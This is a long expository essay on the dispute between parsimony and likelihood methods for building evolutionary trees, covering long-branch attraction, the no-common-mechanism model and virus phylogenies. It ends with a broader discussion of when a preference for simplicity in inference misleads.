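Every method can fail, but not always in the same way. Parsimony fails under Felsenstein's model, which was about as simple as a model of evolution can be, except that some lineages changed more than others. Likelihood also fails if its model is bad enough. But biologists can compare a model with their data, as Boussau and colleagues did when they checked how many different amino acids their models predicted at each position, and replace it if it fits poorly. They can't check a count of changes in this way. Statistical phylogeneticists therefore argue that parsimony also makes assumptions about evolution, and that writing down a model merely exposes such assumptions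 to examination.

Siddall and Kluge try to block that argument by separating models from background knowledge. Cladists assume that the species share a common ancestry, did not arise by hybridisation and inherited their features. According to Siddall and Kluge, these assumptions are necessary for the inference but don't influence which tree is chosen. A likelihood analysis may assume that one kind of DNA change is twice as common as another, which does influence the choice. The distinction is sensible, but parsimony also makes an assumption that influences the choice, because it counts a change as one step on any branch, however long. Siddall and Kluge mention that parsimony can become consistent if biologists first correct the sequences for changes that left no visible trace. They reject the correction because parsimony would then lose its Popperian justification, so they put that justification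 ahead of getting the tree right.

They also write that if the data are "lying to us", then the best corroborated hypothesis ought to be false. But in Felsenstein's example the data are good, and likelihood recovers the true tree from them. Parsimony goes wrong because it leaves out much of the evidence.

Siddall and Kluge's strongest point is that a method that recovers the true tree from simulated data has been tested only on the processes somebody thought to simulate. In the 1990s David Hillis and others partly answered this objection by growing lines of bacteriophage, viruses that infect bacteria, and recording each split. This gave them real organisms with a known tree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these experiments and the simulations of the time largely confirmed that parsimony is prone to long-branch attraction and that model-based methods avoid it. However,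 no such experiment can reproduce hundreds of millions of years of evolution.

Inconsistency was therefore a fair objection to parsimony as a general method for finding the true tree, but it never proved that any particular parsimony tree is wrong. It also does not apply to a purely methodological preference for the shortest tree, like Brower's.

### When the long branches are relatives

The cladists also had a counterexample. In 1998 Siddall moved the two long branches so that they sat next to each other on the true tree, and named this arrangement the Farris zone. In his simulations, parsimony found the true tree more often than likelihood did. He claimed that likelihood tends to separate fast-changing lineages that are close relatives, and called this "long-branch repulsion".

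The model from Felsenstein's proof shows why parsimony does so well here. Keep the true tree as (AB)(CD), and keep 0.4 as the probability of change on a long branch and 0.1 on a short one, but give the long branches to A and B:

| | A and C on long branches | A and B on long branches |
|---|---|---|
| Characters supporting (AB)(CD), the true tree | 6.82% | 14.92% |
| Characters supporting (AC)(BD) | 12.42% | 4.32% |
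| Characters supporting (AD)(BC) | 5.22% | 4.32% |

Parsimony now favours the true tree by a wide margin, but most of its support comes from the same source as its earlier error. In 11.66 per cent of characters, both long branches change and no other branch does, so the two long-branched species match by coincidence. Such characters supported the wrong tree when those species were A and C, and now they support the right one. Only 2.92 per cent of characters support the true tree because of a single change on the middle branch, which is the kind of evidence parsimony is meant to count.

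If the middle branch instead has no length, the four lineages split at the same moment and A is no closer to B than to C or D. Support for grouping A with B falls only from 14.92 to 13.32 per cent, while support for each rival grouping stays at 4.32 per cent. Parsimony would therefore favour grouping A with B almost as strongly even if the two were not more closely related.

David Swofford and colleagues replied to Siddall in 2001 that parsimony gets the right answer in the Farris zone for a bad reason. Parsimony tends to put long branches together whether or not they belong together, and Siddall tested it on trees where they do. A flu test that came out positive for everyone with a fever would have the same flaw. Among feverish patients who do have flu, it would always be right, and it would beat a test that detects the virus but sometimes misses a case. That would not be a good reason for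 a doctor to prefer it, because those patients would have tested positive even without flu.

Likelihood does poorly in the Farris zone because the characters hold little evidence for the correct tree. A and B have both changed so much that they match in only 52 per cent of characters, while two unrelated sequences of 0s and 1s would match in 50 per cent. A matches C more often, in 56.4 per cent. A method that allows for coincidental matches should give an uncertain answer when there are few characters, and likelihood does converge on the correct tree as characters are added.

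One could still defend the bias by showing that long branches in nature usually belong to close relatives, since a method that groups them would then usually be right. Bergsten noted that close relatives may inherit a fast rate of change from their common ancestor. But this defence would rest on a factual claim about how evolution proceeds, and Farris had recommended parsimony because it needs no such claim.

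### How often the choice changes the tree

In 2011 Rindal and Brower tried to measure how much the choice between parsimony and model-based methods matters in ordinary research, by looking at published studies whose authors had analysed their data with both. The authors deemed the differences between the trees significant in only three of 411 studies, according to Brower's 2017 review of the consistency debate. Brower concludes that if parsimony regularly produces wrong trees, then so do the models, and that the models' extra assumptions bring no benefit.

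The survey is good evidence that long-branch attraction does not ruin the typical study. It fits Huelsenbeck and Lander's finding that parsimony is rarely inconsistent on randomly generated trees when species are densely sampled. But it can't show that the trees are right, since two methods can make the same mistake. The simplest models are also somewhat vulnerable to long-branch attraction, so agreement between parsimony and one of them is weak reassurance where that problem is suspected.

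The count also depends on what the authors thought worth mentioning. Researchers placing one family of beetles may not mention a rearrangement elsewhere in the tree. The choice of method also matters more in some studies than in the average one. Long-branch attraction threatens groups with few living relatives and very old splits, and biologists often argue about where those groups belong. Strepsiptera is an example that counts against the cladists. In 1997 Siddall and Kluge cited evidence from two genes and from anatomy that these insects were the closest relatives of flies, but whole genomes later placed them with the beetles.

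Agreement between the two methods is no reason to prefer parsimony either. If both produce the same branching order, the model's only disadvantage is that it takes more computing time, and it also estimates branch lengths.

### How the models won for DNA

Those extra estimates helped to change minds. *#ParsimonyGate* is an essay by a self-described reformed "hardcore" cladist who trained in the early 2000s at the University of Michigan and the American Museum of Natural History, both strongholds of the movement. As a student, the author believed that parsimony was the only reasonable method because the alternatives assumed too much about how DNA changes. That view changed when the author wanted to know when lineages had split, which requires a model of how sequences change over time that parsimony does not supply. The author found that parsimony usually gave the same branching order as the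 other methods.

For DNA and protein sequences, the statistical school has won. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls likelihood methods the most commonly used in phylogenetics, and Bayesian methods, which add prior probabilities to the likelihoods, fairly common. The statistical school won because explicit models gave biologists something they could test and improve, and simulation let them compare methods on known trees. No philosophical argument brought about the change, and both sides still claim Popper's support.

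Computing power then made the methods practical. In 1969 even a modest increase in a model's complexity took more computer time than most biologists could spare. Felsenstein's 1981 algorithm made likelihood feasible, and in the 1990s three groups independently worked out how to do Bayesian analyses of trees. Their programs move randomly from tree to tree, spending the most time on the most probable ones. Some of this software still uses parsimony, because a parsimony tree is quick to build and makes a good starting point for a slower search.

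The editors of *Cladistics* were therefore defending a minority position in their January 2016 editorial. They asked authors to analyse phylogenetic data with parsimony, and to show the parsimony tree if other methods agreed with it. Authors who preferred a less parsimonious tree could present it, but "should be prepared to defend it on philosophical grounds". The editors dismissed statistical inconsistency as a hypothetical problem, arguing that any method may give inaccurate results. They did not consider whether some methods do so more often than others.

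Biologists responded on Twitter under the label #parsimonygate. Brower, one of the editors, collected some of the insults, among them "parsimony as a religion" and "anachronistic crap". He says the editors only wanted to reduce the large number of manuscripts that had little to do with the journal's approach, sent by authors attracted by its high citation rate. Some responses were milder. *That editorial in Cladistics* (2016), a blog post by a biologist with mixed feelings about the affair, notes that the journal had already asked its author for parsimony trees some years before. *#ParsimonyGate*, whose author had recently published a Bayesian analysis in the journal, called the editorial a step backwards mainly because it sounded so uninviting. The editors would hardly have needed such a rule if most people submitting papers had still chosen parsimony themselves.

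### Bones, wings and fossils

Biologists still dispute the use of parsimony for anatomical data. Such data matter because most fossils have no DNA to sequence, so anatomy is the only evidence of where they belong on the evolutionary tree. Parsimony remains the predominant method for analyzing anatomical data, according to *Performance of tree-building methods using a morphological dataset and a well-supported Hexapoda*.

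The main alternative is the Mkv model, which Paul Lewis adapted in 2001 from models of DNA evolution. It assumes that if one character is likely to change more on one branch than on another, every other character is too, in the same proportion. That is plausible for DNA, where mutations accumulate across the whole genome, but less so for anatomy, where a lineage's wings may change rapidly while its legs stay the same.

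Goloboff, Pittman and colleagues (2018) tested the assumption in *Morphological Data Sets Fit a Common Mechanism Much More Poorly than DNA*. If it holds, branch lengths estimated from one region of the body should correlate with those estimated from another. The team simulated data under the model to find out how strong the correlation should be, then compared this with eight large anatomical data sets. Only 3 of 79 comparisons between body regions were compatible with the model, compared with 28 of 66 between stretches of DNA. The team also simulated characters that change only in certain parts of the tree, which gave correlations like those in the real anatomical data. On these simulated data, parsimony did as well as Bayesian analysis or better.

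This is a serious problem for Mkv, but it doesn't vindicate parsimony. The no-common-mechanism model, under which parsimony and likelihood choose the same tree, also failed the team's tests. *Performance of tree-building methods using a morphological dataset and a well-supported Hexapoda* lists several other simulations in which Bayesian analysis recovered the true tree more often than parsimony. It also cites one in which Bayesian analysis and a version of parsimony that gives less weight to characters with a lot of homoplasy converged as the data increased. Siddall and Kluge's complaint about simulation is strongest here, because which method performs best depends on how the simulated bones evolve, and biologists know much less about that than about how DNA evolves.

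Biologists can avoid the problem by comparing anatomical trees with molecular trees of the same species. *Phylogenetic congruence, conflict and consilience between molecular and morphological data* reports that Bayesian trees from anatomy were significantly closer to the molecular trees than parsimony trees were. The comparison used consensus trees, which summarise many candidate trees and can leave doubtful groupings unresolved. Much of the Bayesian advantage came from a difference in how fully the two methods' consensus trees were resolved. When the researchers compared each method's best fully resolved tree, they found no difference in closeness to the molecular trees.

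Many anatomists respond by running both parsimony and Bayesian analyses. A recent study of 97 anatomical characters, *Systematics of giant neotropical fireflies and their kin*, is a typical example of this caution. Simple parsimony found 120 equally short trees. The researchers also ran parsimony with five different penalties for homoplasy, then ran a Bayesian analysis.

### Fourteen million virus genomes

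Parsimony became central to molecular research again during the COVID-19 pandemic. By early 2023, public databases held over 14 million genomes of the virus, and laboratories were adding tens of thousands more every day. Health officials wanted an up-to-date evolutionary tree of all these genomes to follow new variants and trace how infections spread.

Kramer, Thornlow and colleagues (2023), in *Online Phylogenetics with matOptimize Produces Equivalent Trees and is Dramatically More Efficient*, fed genomes to several programs in batches of about 5,000 to imitate the course of the pandemic. They stopped any run that took more than 24 hours. The parsimony programs UShER and matOptimize produced trees equivalent to those from popular likelihood programs and ran thousands of times faster. They were also the only programs then available that could update a tree of every known genome each day.

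Parsimony worked here because almost all the branches were short. Biologists had sampled the virus so densely that most genomes differed very little from some other genome in the collection. In a tree of 364,427 samples, 82 per cent of the inferred ancestors had a sampled descendant with an identical genome, so biologists had in effect observed those ancestors. Homoplasy was common: of the 29,903 positions in the genome, 19,090 had mutated on at least two branches, and nearly 5,000 had mutated more than ten times. But these repeats were scattered over hundreds of thousands of branches. Parsimony fails when parallel changes on particular long branches outnumber the changes on the short branch between them. With almost no long branches, this tree had too little homoplasy in any one part to cause that failure, despite the large total.

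Howard-Snyder, Dumm and colleagues (2025) simulated the virus's evolution in *The structure of deviations from maximum parsimony for densely-sampled data and applications*. They found that the true tree was still rarely among the shortest, though it mostly differed from them in small, local ways. In at least 53.5 per cent of 200 simulations, the whole difference between the true tree and the nearest shortest tree came from mutations that had each arisen separately on sister branches. There is also no single shortest tree to report. For one set of 620 distinct sequences, the team's software found more than 10²⁰ trees that tied for the lowest mutation count it could reach.

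Errors in the sequences also cause trouble, because a laboratory fault that recurs in many samples looks just like a mutation that arose many times. In *Addressing pandemic-wide systematic errors in the SARS-CoV-2 phylogeny* (2026), Hunt, Hinrichs and colleagues set out to correct such errors across the global tree.

The researchers use parsimony as a fast approximation to likelihood where theory and simulation both indicate that the two will nearly agree. None of this work depends on Farris's philosophy. Kramer and colleagues expect parsimony to suit other densely sampled pathogens, such as mpox and tuberculosis. They warn that it may be less useful for deeper histories, like that of the insects, and for some fast-changing viruses, such as HIV-1.

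## What must be true of evolution for the simplest tree to be the best supported?

Biologists can safely use parsimony to build virus trees because nearly all the branches are short. Many defenders of parsimony wanted a more general justification. From 1973 onwards, biologists and mathematicians looked for models of evolution under which parsimony and maximum likelihood rank trees in the same order. If such a model were believable, the statistical school would have to accept parsimony by its own standards. Researchers might also learn from the models what parsimony assumes about evolution, which Farris and his critics disagreed about.

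### Reconstructing the ancestors along with the tree

Farris found the first match in 1973 by estimating the ancestral states along with the tree. His model assumes little, and Sober notes that it doesn't even require all changes in a character to be equally probable.

Felsenstein answered in the same year with a counterexample. In his 1978 paper he traced the problem to the ancestral states, which are nuisance parameters when the goal is only to find the tree. An ordinary likelihood calculation adds up the probabilities of all the possible sets of ancestral states, while Farris's uses only the most probable set. The two can rank trees differently, because many slightly less probable sets on one tree can together make the data more probable than a single set does on another.

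Felsenstein had his own argument that parsimony and likelihood can choose the same tree. His likelihood sums over all possible histories, and the two methods agree if change is very improbable. Suppose that the chance of change is one in a thousand on every branch, and that A and B share a state that C and D lack. On (AB)(CD), one change on the middle branch produces this pattern, with a probability of about 0.001. On (AC)(BD), the pattern takes two changes, either on the branches to A and B or on those to C and D, so its probability is about 0.000002. The character therefore favours (AB)(CD) by a factor of about 500. When change is this rare, histories with extra changes add almost nothing to the likelihood, so the tree with the fewest changes has the highest likelihood. But Felsenstein thought that most data sets require too many changes per character to meet this condition.

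In 1997, Chris Tuffley and Mike Steel proved a related condition on the data themselves. As *Non-hereditary maximum parsimony trees* (2010) states it, if the data contain enough characters that are the same in every species, the maximum likelihood tree under a simple symmetric model is also a most parsimonious tree. Having many unchanging characters is a sign that evolution has been slow.

In 1990 Nick Goldman found a match that returns to estimating the ancestors. He gave every branch the same probability of change, p. A tree of n species has 2n − 3 branches if we ignore the root, so m characters have (2n − 3)m opportunities to change. Suppose that each character has two states, that p is below one half, and that S changes occur once we have filled in the ancestral states. The likelihood is then proportional to

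p^S × (1 − p)^((2n − 3)m − S)

Each extra change replaces a factor of 1 − p with the smaller factor p, so the tree and ancestral states with the fewest changes have the highest likelihood, whatever the value of p.

This match has the same weakness as Farris's. Ancestral states are outcomes of a random process, and Goldman chose their best values as if they were fixed features of the model. *A Bayesian Perspective on a Non-parsimonious Parsimony Model* (Huelsenbeck, Ané and colleagues, 2008) quotes his own warning that parsimony risks inconsistency by "estimating random variables as though they were (incidental) parameters". An incidental parameter affects only some of the observations. An ancestor's state at one DNA position, for example, affects only the data at that position, whereas the tree affects the data at every position and is therefore called a structural parameter.

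### A separate rate for every character on every branch

The match between parsimony and maximum likelihood that attracted the most attention comes from Tuffley and Steel's no-common-mechanism model, which lets every character have its own rate of change on every branch. Under this model, the two methods choose exactly the same tree or trees, whatever the data, and the match does not rely on reconstructing ancestors. The model has some biological appeal. *Can we avoid 'SIN' in the house of 'No Common Mechanism'?* (Steel 2009) quotes an earlier complaint by J. A. Cavender that the usual assumption makes an insect species as likely to lose its wings as to lose a spot of colour.

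For two-state characters, the probability of a character's pattern is a sum over ancestral states, and each branch's probability of change enters that sum only to the first power. If we vary the probability for one branch and hold the others fixed, the sum changes linearly, so it always reaches its maximum at one end of the range. The range runs from 0 to one half, the value for an endlessly long branch, where the character changes so many times that its final state is random.

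A branch set to 0 forces its two ends to match. A branch set to one half in effect cuts the tree, since the state at one end then reveals nothing about the state at the other. The cuts sort the species into groups. Every species in a group must have the same state, and each group has a probability of one half of having the state we observe. To make the pattern as probable as possible, we want few groups, but each must be uniform. Getting there takes one cut for each change that parsimony would count, and s cuts make s + 1 groups:

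Highest likelihood for one character = (1/2)^(s + 1)

Each additional change therefore halves the likelihood, whichever branch it falls on. In the invented data set of 12 characters, the trees (AB)(CD), (AC)(BD) and (AD)(BC) needed 14, 18 and 20 changes, so their likelihoods are (1/2)²⁶, (1/2)³⁰ and (1/2)³². The first likelihood is 16 times the second and 64 times the third. With the four letters of DNA, each extra change divides the likelihood by four instead of two, but the ranking is the same.

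The price of this result is a huge number of parameters. The table compares some models for n species and m characters:

| What the analysis estimates besides the tree | Number of unknowns | With 10 species and 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| One length per branch, shared by all characters | 2n − 3 | 17 |
| One probability of change for all branches, plus every ancestral state (Goldman) | 1 + (n − 2)m | 8,001 |
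| A separate length for each character on each branch (no common mechanism) | (2n − 3)m | 17,000 |
| A separate probability for each of the 12 possible DNA changes, for each character on each branch | 12(2n − 3)m | 204,000 |

Ten species with 1,000 characters supply only 10,000 observed states, so the no-common-mechanism model has more unknowns than observations. Steel suspects that William of Ockham would not have considered it parsimonious. Yet parsimony, which minimizes the number of changes, chooses the same tree as maximum likelihood does under this model. An ordinary likelihood analysis accepts more changes but uses only 17 branch lengths. Which method is simpler therefore depends on whether one counts changes or parameters.

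### Fifty pennies, each tossed once

Sober explains the danger of so many parameters with fifty pennies, each tossed once. In a simple model, all the pennies have the same probability of landing heads, which is estimated from the share that did. In a more realistic model, each penny has its own probability. The best estimate is then 1 for every penny that landed heads and 0 for every penny that landed tails. This model fits the results perfectly and predicts that a second round of tosses will repeat them. Only tossing the same pennies again would improve the estimates, since each new penny adds another unknown probability.

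Evolution has produced each DNA position only once, and nobody can rerun it, so the estimates under the no-common-mechanism model are as extreme as those for the pennies. Each branch length for each character can be set to zero or infinity.

Bad estimates of nuisance parameters don't always matter. Even if every penny has its own bias, the share of heads is still a good estimate of the average bias. In other problems, bad estimates of the nuisance parameters also distort the estimate of the quantity of interest. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott gave the classic example in 1948. Suppose we measure many objects, twice each, to find out how much an instrument's readings vary. The true length of each object is a nuisance parameter, and its maximum likelihood estimate is the midpoint of the two readings. On average, the readings are closer to their midpoint than to the true length.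 Maximum likelihood therefore puts the variance of the readings at half its true value, and measuring a million more objects doesn't correct it. The fault is in the method rather than the data, since someone who understands the problem can correct the estimate by doubling it.

With trees, the effect is that the analysis can't detect which branches are long. In the four-species case, an ordinary likelihood analysis infers that A's branch is long from the characters in which only A differs. Under the no-common-mechanism model, A's rate in one character is unrelated to its rate in any other, so those characters provide no evidence about its rate in the rest. Maximum likelihood under that model then converges on the wrong tree, just as parsimony does. The model is still true in this case, because it allows rates to differ between characters but doesn't require them to.

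Still, Steel warns that a growing number of parameters doesn't by itself mean a method must fail. He proves that, under the no-common-mechanism model, no method is consistent for two-state characters if the rates can vary freely from one character to the next. With four states, as in DNA, a consistent method exists, though it isn't maximum likelihood and might need an extremely large amount of data. If every change produced a state never seen before, homoplasy would be impossible, so there would be no coincidental matches to mislead, and maximum likelihood would be consistent despite the extra parameters.

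### Farris's argument from realism

In 2008, Farris used Tuffley and Steel's theorem to argue for parsimony. He argued that the no-common-mechanism model is realistic because it allows rates to vary without requiring it, and so applies to almost any situation. Since likelihood under this model selects the most parsimonious trees, he concluded that those trees have the greatest power to explain the observations.

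The four-species case is a counterexample to the argument's premise that a more general model always leads to safer conclusions. The most complex model in the table also lets the 12 kinds of DNA change have different probabilities, which is surely more realistic. But as Sober points out, the model can then give the data a likelihood of 1 on any tree, by making each required change certain. Someone who judged trees by their likelihoods under the most general model available would therefore have no reason to prefer one tree over another.

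Statisticians usually ask whether extra parameters improve the fit enough to justify their number. One common measure, the Akaike information criterion, estimates how well a fitted model would predict new data. It takes the logarithm of the model's highest likelihood and subtracts the number of parameters, so an extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by more than 1 to be worth including. Holder, Lewis and Swofford (2010) prove in *The Akaike Information Criterion Will Not Choose the No Common Mechanism Model* that, for data sets with three or more characters, the criterion never favors that model over the simplest standard model, which has one length per branch for all characters.

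Their proof shows that, for DNA, giving each character its own length on a branch can raise the log-likelihood by at most ln(1.75), or about 0.56, per character. With 10 species and 1,000 characters, the largest possible gain is about 9,500, and the model needs 16,983 extra parameters to get it. By this criterion, biologists can therefore reject the no-common-mechanism model without looking at their data. The criterion may not be valid here, because its mathematical justification assumes many more observations than parameters. Holder and colleagues acknowledge this, but a model with too many parameters for the test to be valid is also a poor justification for parsimony.

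Sober thinks the same criterion can help answer the main complaint against likelihood, that it requires a model nobody believes. Biologists can use it to score every combination of a tree and a model of evolution, then see whether one tree does well across many models, without assuming that any of the models is true.

### What does parsimony assume?

If the matching models are so implausible, parsimony may seem to assume something implausible too. Felsenstein drew a similar conclusion from his own matching model. He wrote in his 1981 paper *Evolutionary Trees from DNA Sequences* that parsimony methods "implicitly assume that change is improbable a priori".

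Sober thinks that this confuses necessary conditions with sufficient ones. An assumption is a necessary condition, meaning that the claim can't be true unless the assumption is. His example is the sentence "Jones is poor but honest", which assumes that poverty and honesty conflict. A matching model is only a sufficient condition. Living in Paris is sufficient for living in France, but living in France doesn't require living in Paris.

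To apply this to parsimony, Sober needs a standard for when the method is legitimate. He proposes that it is legitimate when it ranks trees in the same order as likelihood does, much as the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales rank objects in the same order of temperature. An assumption of parsimony is then anything that must be true for the two rankings to agree. The no-common-mechanism model guarantees that they agree. So if the model is true, everything that agreement requires is true as well:

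no common mechanism → the rankings agree → whatever parsimony assumes

So if the no-common-mechanism model could be true while some claim about evolution is false, parsimony doesn't assume that claim. The model sets no limit on how often characters change, so it could be true even if homoplasy were widespread. Parsimony therefore doesn't assume that change is rare, and Farris had always said it didn't.

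The same test can be run with other matching models. Under the no-common-mechanism model, every change in a character on a given branch is equally probable, so natural selection can't favour one state over another. Parsimony doesn't assume this, because Felsenstein's match for rare change doesn't require it.

The test can show that parsimony doesn't make a particular assumption, but it can't show that parsimony does make one. Sober adds a second test for that purpose. If the two methods disagree under some model, parsimony assumes that the model is false. They do disagree in the four-species case when P is 0.4 and Q is 0.1, so parsimony assumes at least that evolution doesn't fit that model. The second test doesn't show which part of the model has to be false.

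Felsenstein could object to Sober's standard on the grounds that a legitimate method has to be consistent. Agreeing with likelihood under the no-common-mechanism model would then not justify parsimony, because both methods are inconsistent there. Yet consistency does not require change to be rare either. In the four-species case, parsimony is consistent when P² is less than Q(1 − Q). If all five branches have the same probability of change, the condition is that P is less than one half. Given enough data, parsimony would therefore find the true tree even if every branch had a 40 per cent chance of change.

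Parsimony still does better when change is rare, even if the branches are unequal, because it succeeds at any fixed ratio of P to Q once both are small enough. This may be why biologists so often mistook the rarity of change for an assumption of parsimony.

### Where the match breaks down

Mareike Fischer and Bhalchandra Thatte showed, according to Steel, that the match with the no-common-mechanism model fails if branch lengths have an upper limit. It also fails under a *molecular clock*, the assumption that all lineages change at the same rate, so that all living species are equally far from the root. Both restrictions interfere with the extreme branch lengths that the match needs. Under a clock, for instance, two sister species must have branches of equal length, so we can't set one to zero and the other to infinity.

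An upper limit on each branch's probability of change matters because it lets more than one history contribute to a tree's likelihood. The two-state character that groups A with B needs two changes on the tree (AC)(BD). Suppose that no branch can have a probability of change above 0.1. If only the branches to A and B can change, the pattern has a probability of 0.005. If all four outer branches can change, the probability rises to 0.0081, because changes on the branches to C and D can also produce the pattern. Parsimony does not depend on how many equally short histories a tree offers. With the limit, likelihood does, so the two methods can favor different trees. No real lineage has had infinite time to evolve, so some upper limit is more realistic than none.

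Another way to control the extra parameters is to average over them, as Bayesians do, which requires a probability for each possible value. Sober notes that in his family example, one could estimate the probabilities for the father's unknown genotype by observing how often different genotypes mate. Nobody has comparable data for the rates of change along ancient branches, so the choice of probabilities is partly subjective.

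Huelsenbeck and colleagues applied the Bayesian treatment to the no-common-mechanism model. They assumed that branch lengths were independent across branches and DNA positions, and gave each length the same prior, with an average of 0.1 changes. In their analysis of five sets of real sequences, covering 17 to 500 species, the averaged likelihood was little more than a rescaled count of changes. Each additional change reduced a tree's likelihood by a factor of about 31.

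The method also remained subject to long-branch attraction. Huelsenbeck and colleagues simulated DNA on four-species trees with two long branches that were not neighbours. When these were 10 or 20 times as long as the others, the chance of recovering the true tree fell towards zero as the sequences grew longer. They concluded that the prior had not corrected the problems with the model, which they call "very peculiar".

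The reason is that averaging removes the variation the model was supposed to allow. With the same independent prior everywhere, every branch has the same average probability of change for every character, about 9 per cent with the prior the team used. Steel remarks that the averaged model is therefore equivalent to one with a single length for all branches and all characters, which is so restrictive that no biologist would ordinarily use it. Goldman's match had started from the same restriction. Huelsenbeck and colleagues suggest a prior that lets a branch's lengths be correlated across characters, since all the characters on a branch had the same amount of time to change.

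Parsimony does not do best even when rates really do vary independently from character to character. Holder and colleagues explain that the data then look just like data from a tree whose branches are all equally long. Almost any method will find that tree if there has been little change, but if there has been a lot, parsimony can become inconsistent, while likelihood with one length per branch does not.

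Parsimony beat standard likelihood in a 2004 study by Bryan Kolaczkowski and Joseph Thornton. They mixed characters that had evolved with different sets of branch lengths on the same tree. Likelihood did worse because it fitted one set of lengths to all the characters, and that average described none of them well. Parsimony avoided this error because it never estimates branch lengths. But Matthew Spencer and colleagues found in 2005 that a simple likelihood model did better than parsimony on average over a wider range of such mixtures. Likelihood also worked well on the original mixtures once they let it fit more than one set of branch lengths.

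## When does a preference for simplicity mislead?

Parsimony is a good guide to evolutionary trees only where the number of changes a tree requires tracks something else, such as the probability of the data. Sober (1994), in *Let's Razor Ockham's Razor*, extends this view to every subject. He borrows a comparison from Aristotle, who argued that a good general and a good flute player need have nothing in common that makes them both good. Likewise, simplicity arguments may work for different reasons in physics and in biology. There is then no single principle of simplicity to defend or attack, so to find out when a preference for simplicity misleads, we have to ask what is supposed to justify it in each case.

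### What simplicity can stand in for

Sometimes the simpler hypothesis makes the data more probable. Suppose two students give the same wrong answer in an exam, and only one student in 200 makes that mistake. If one copied from the other, the match was almost certain, but if they worked independently, the second student had a 1 in 200 chance of matching the first. The match therefore favours copying, the hypothesis with a single cause, by a factor of about 200. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls inferring a common cause an important use of Ockham's razor, but adds that the inference usually depends on empirical assumptions. The match is evidence of copying, but whether copying is probable also depends on how often students copy.

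Simplicity can also guard against *overfitting*, which happens when a model fits the random noise in its data as well as the pattern. A curve with 21 adjustable coefficients will pass closer to a set of scattered points than a curve with four, but the noise will be different in the next set. Akaike's criterion favors the more complex curve only if its 17 extra coefficients raise the log-likelihood by more than 17. Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories*, argue that data can in this way support one form of curve over another. The data support a forecast that the chosen curve will fit new data from the same source better, though the curve may still be false.

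Learning theory offers a related guarantee. Suppose someone draws up a list of a million rules before seeing the data. A rule that is wrong in 10 per cent of cases has a chance of about 7 in 10 billion of getting 200 random cases right. The chance that any rule this bad on the list gets all 200 right is therefore below one in a thousand, so a rule that does is very probably wrong less than 10 per cent of the time. Computer scientists often fill the list with the shortest rules, but the calculation gives the same result for a million long ones. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail and Louis, 2025) concludes that starting with short rules is a practical convenience. Doing so keeps the list small, and one can lengthen it until it includes the right rule. The paper quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who wrote in 1978 that no "logical argument can possibly connect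 simplicity with credibility".

The most ambitious justification builds the preference for simplicity into the prior. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed treating hypotheses as computer programs that output data, and giving a program of ℓ bits a prior weight of 2^−ℓ, the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. To make a prediction, one averages the predictions of all the programs that fit the data so far, using these weights.

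Suppose a 100-bit program describes the true process. Solomonoff's predictor always includes that program in its average, so however much data there is, it gives the data at least 2^−100 times the probability that the true program does. If a predictor's loss is log₂(1/p) bits each time it gave probability p to what happened, the total loss of Solomonoff's predictor can never exceed the true program's by more than 100 bits. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) gives the general bound on this excess, which is the length of the true program. Because the total excess is bounded, the average excess per prediction must shrink towards zero as the data grow.

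This guarantee is a good reason to trust the method's predictions in the long run, if some program does describe the process. But it is not a reason to think that short programs are more often true, because any prior that gives the true program a probability w has the same guarantee, with log₂(1/w) in place of the length. Some bias against long programs is unavoidable, since there are infinitely many programs and their probabilities can't add up to more than one, so all but a few must have very small probabilities. That doesn't determine which of two fairly short programs should get the higher probability.

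Sober's opponents have looked for a justification that covers every subject. The philosopher Kevin Kelly argues that preferring simplicity is the most efficient way to reach the truth, whether or not simple theories are more probable. Daniel Steel (not the Steel who worked on the no-common-mechanism model) thinks that Sober dismisses this argument too quickly in his book *Ockham's Razors* (Steel 2016). Even if Kelly is right, an efficient method can select false theories before it reaches the true one, so his argument gives little help to someone who must rely on today's simplest theory. The "no free lunch" theorem also supports Sober. It shows that every learning method does no better than guessing when averaged evenly over all possible rules. A preference for short rules can therefore help only where the rules to be learned are shorter than average, and whether they are depends on the subject.

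### Five conditions

Nobody seems to have published a general list of the conditions under which a preference for simplicity goes wrong. The following list is a synthesis of the biological dispute with results from statistics and the theory of computation:

- A. The same observation can easily arise several times independently.
- B. The count of steps or bits does not track their probability.
- C. The verdict changes with the language, or with the choice of what to count.
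- D. No hypothesis under consideration is true, or the number of free parameters grows with the data, so more data need not correct an error.
- E. The data cannot tell the hypotheses apart, so the preference alone decides.

The conditions overlap. Long-branch attraction, for example, meets both A and B, because parallel changes are common on long branches and parsimony still counts each as a full step.

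### Cheap coincidences and unequal steps

A shared mistake is strong evidence of copying only if the mistake is rare. If a misleading textbook diagram leads 60 per cent of the class to the same wrong answer, two students are only about 1.7 times as likely to share that answer if one copied the other as if they worked independently.

A longer exam can make an examiner more likely to accuse the wrong students of copying. Suppose the examiner suspects whichever two students share the most mistakes. Each question has one common mistake, and two weak students who have never met each make it on 60 per cent of the questions, so they share mistakes on about 36 per cent. A third student copies everything from a strong student who is wrong on 10 per cent, so those two share mistakes on 10 per cent. In an exam of 50 questions, the innocent pair shares about 18 mistakes, and the copier and the strong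 student share 5. With 500 questions, the totals are about 180 and 50, and the examiner is almost certain to accuse the wrong pair. The examiner could avoid this by accounting for how often each student makes mistakes, much as likelihood methods account for how much each lineage has changed.

Counting events also misleads when some are more probable than others. Suppose a parcel arrives late and damaged. An overturned van would explain both problems with one event, but might happen to only one parcel in 10,000. If one parcel in 20 is late for ordinary reasons and one in 20 is handled roughly, and the two are independent, both happen to one parcel in 400. The two-event explanation is then 25 times as probable. Counting would be safe if all the events were equally improbable, because each extra event would reduce the probability by the same factor. Sober shows that unequal probabilities can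 likewise reverse which of two evolutionary trees is better supported.

The same problem can affect a count of bits. If programs come from coin tosses, a program's length determines its probability. Another process might produce certain long programs more readily than short ones, and predicting its results would require studying the process itself.

### How the choice of language matters

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. That length depends on the programming language. But a program written in one language will run in another if we put an interpreter in front of it to translate, so switching languages adds at most the interpreter's length, which is the same for every object. Theorists often call this limit "a constant" and ignore it, because it matters less as objects get longer.

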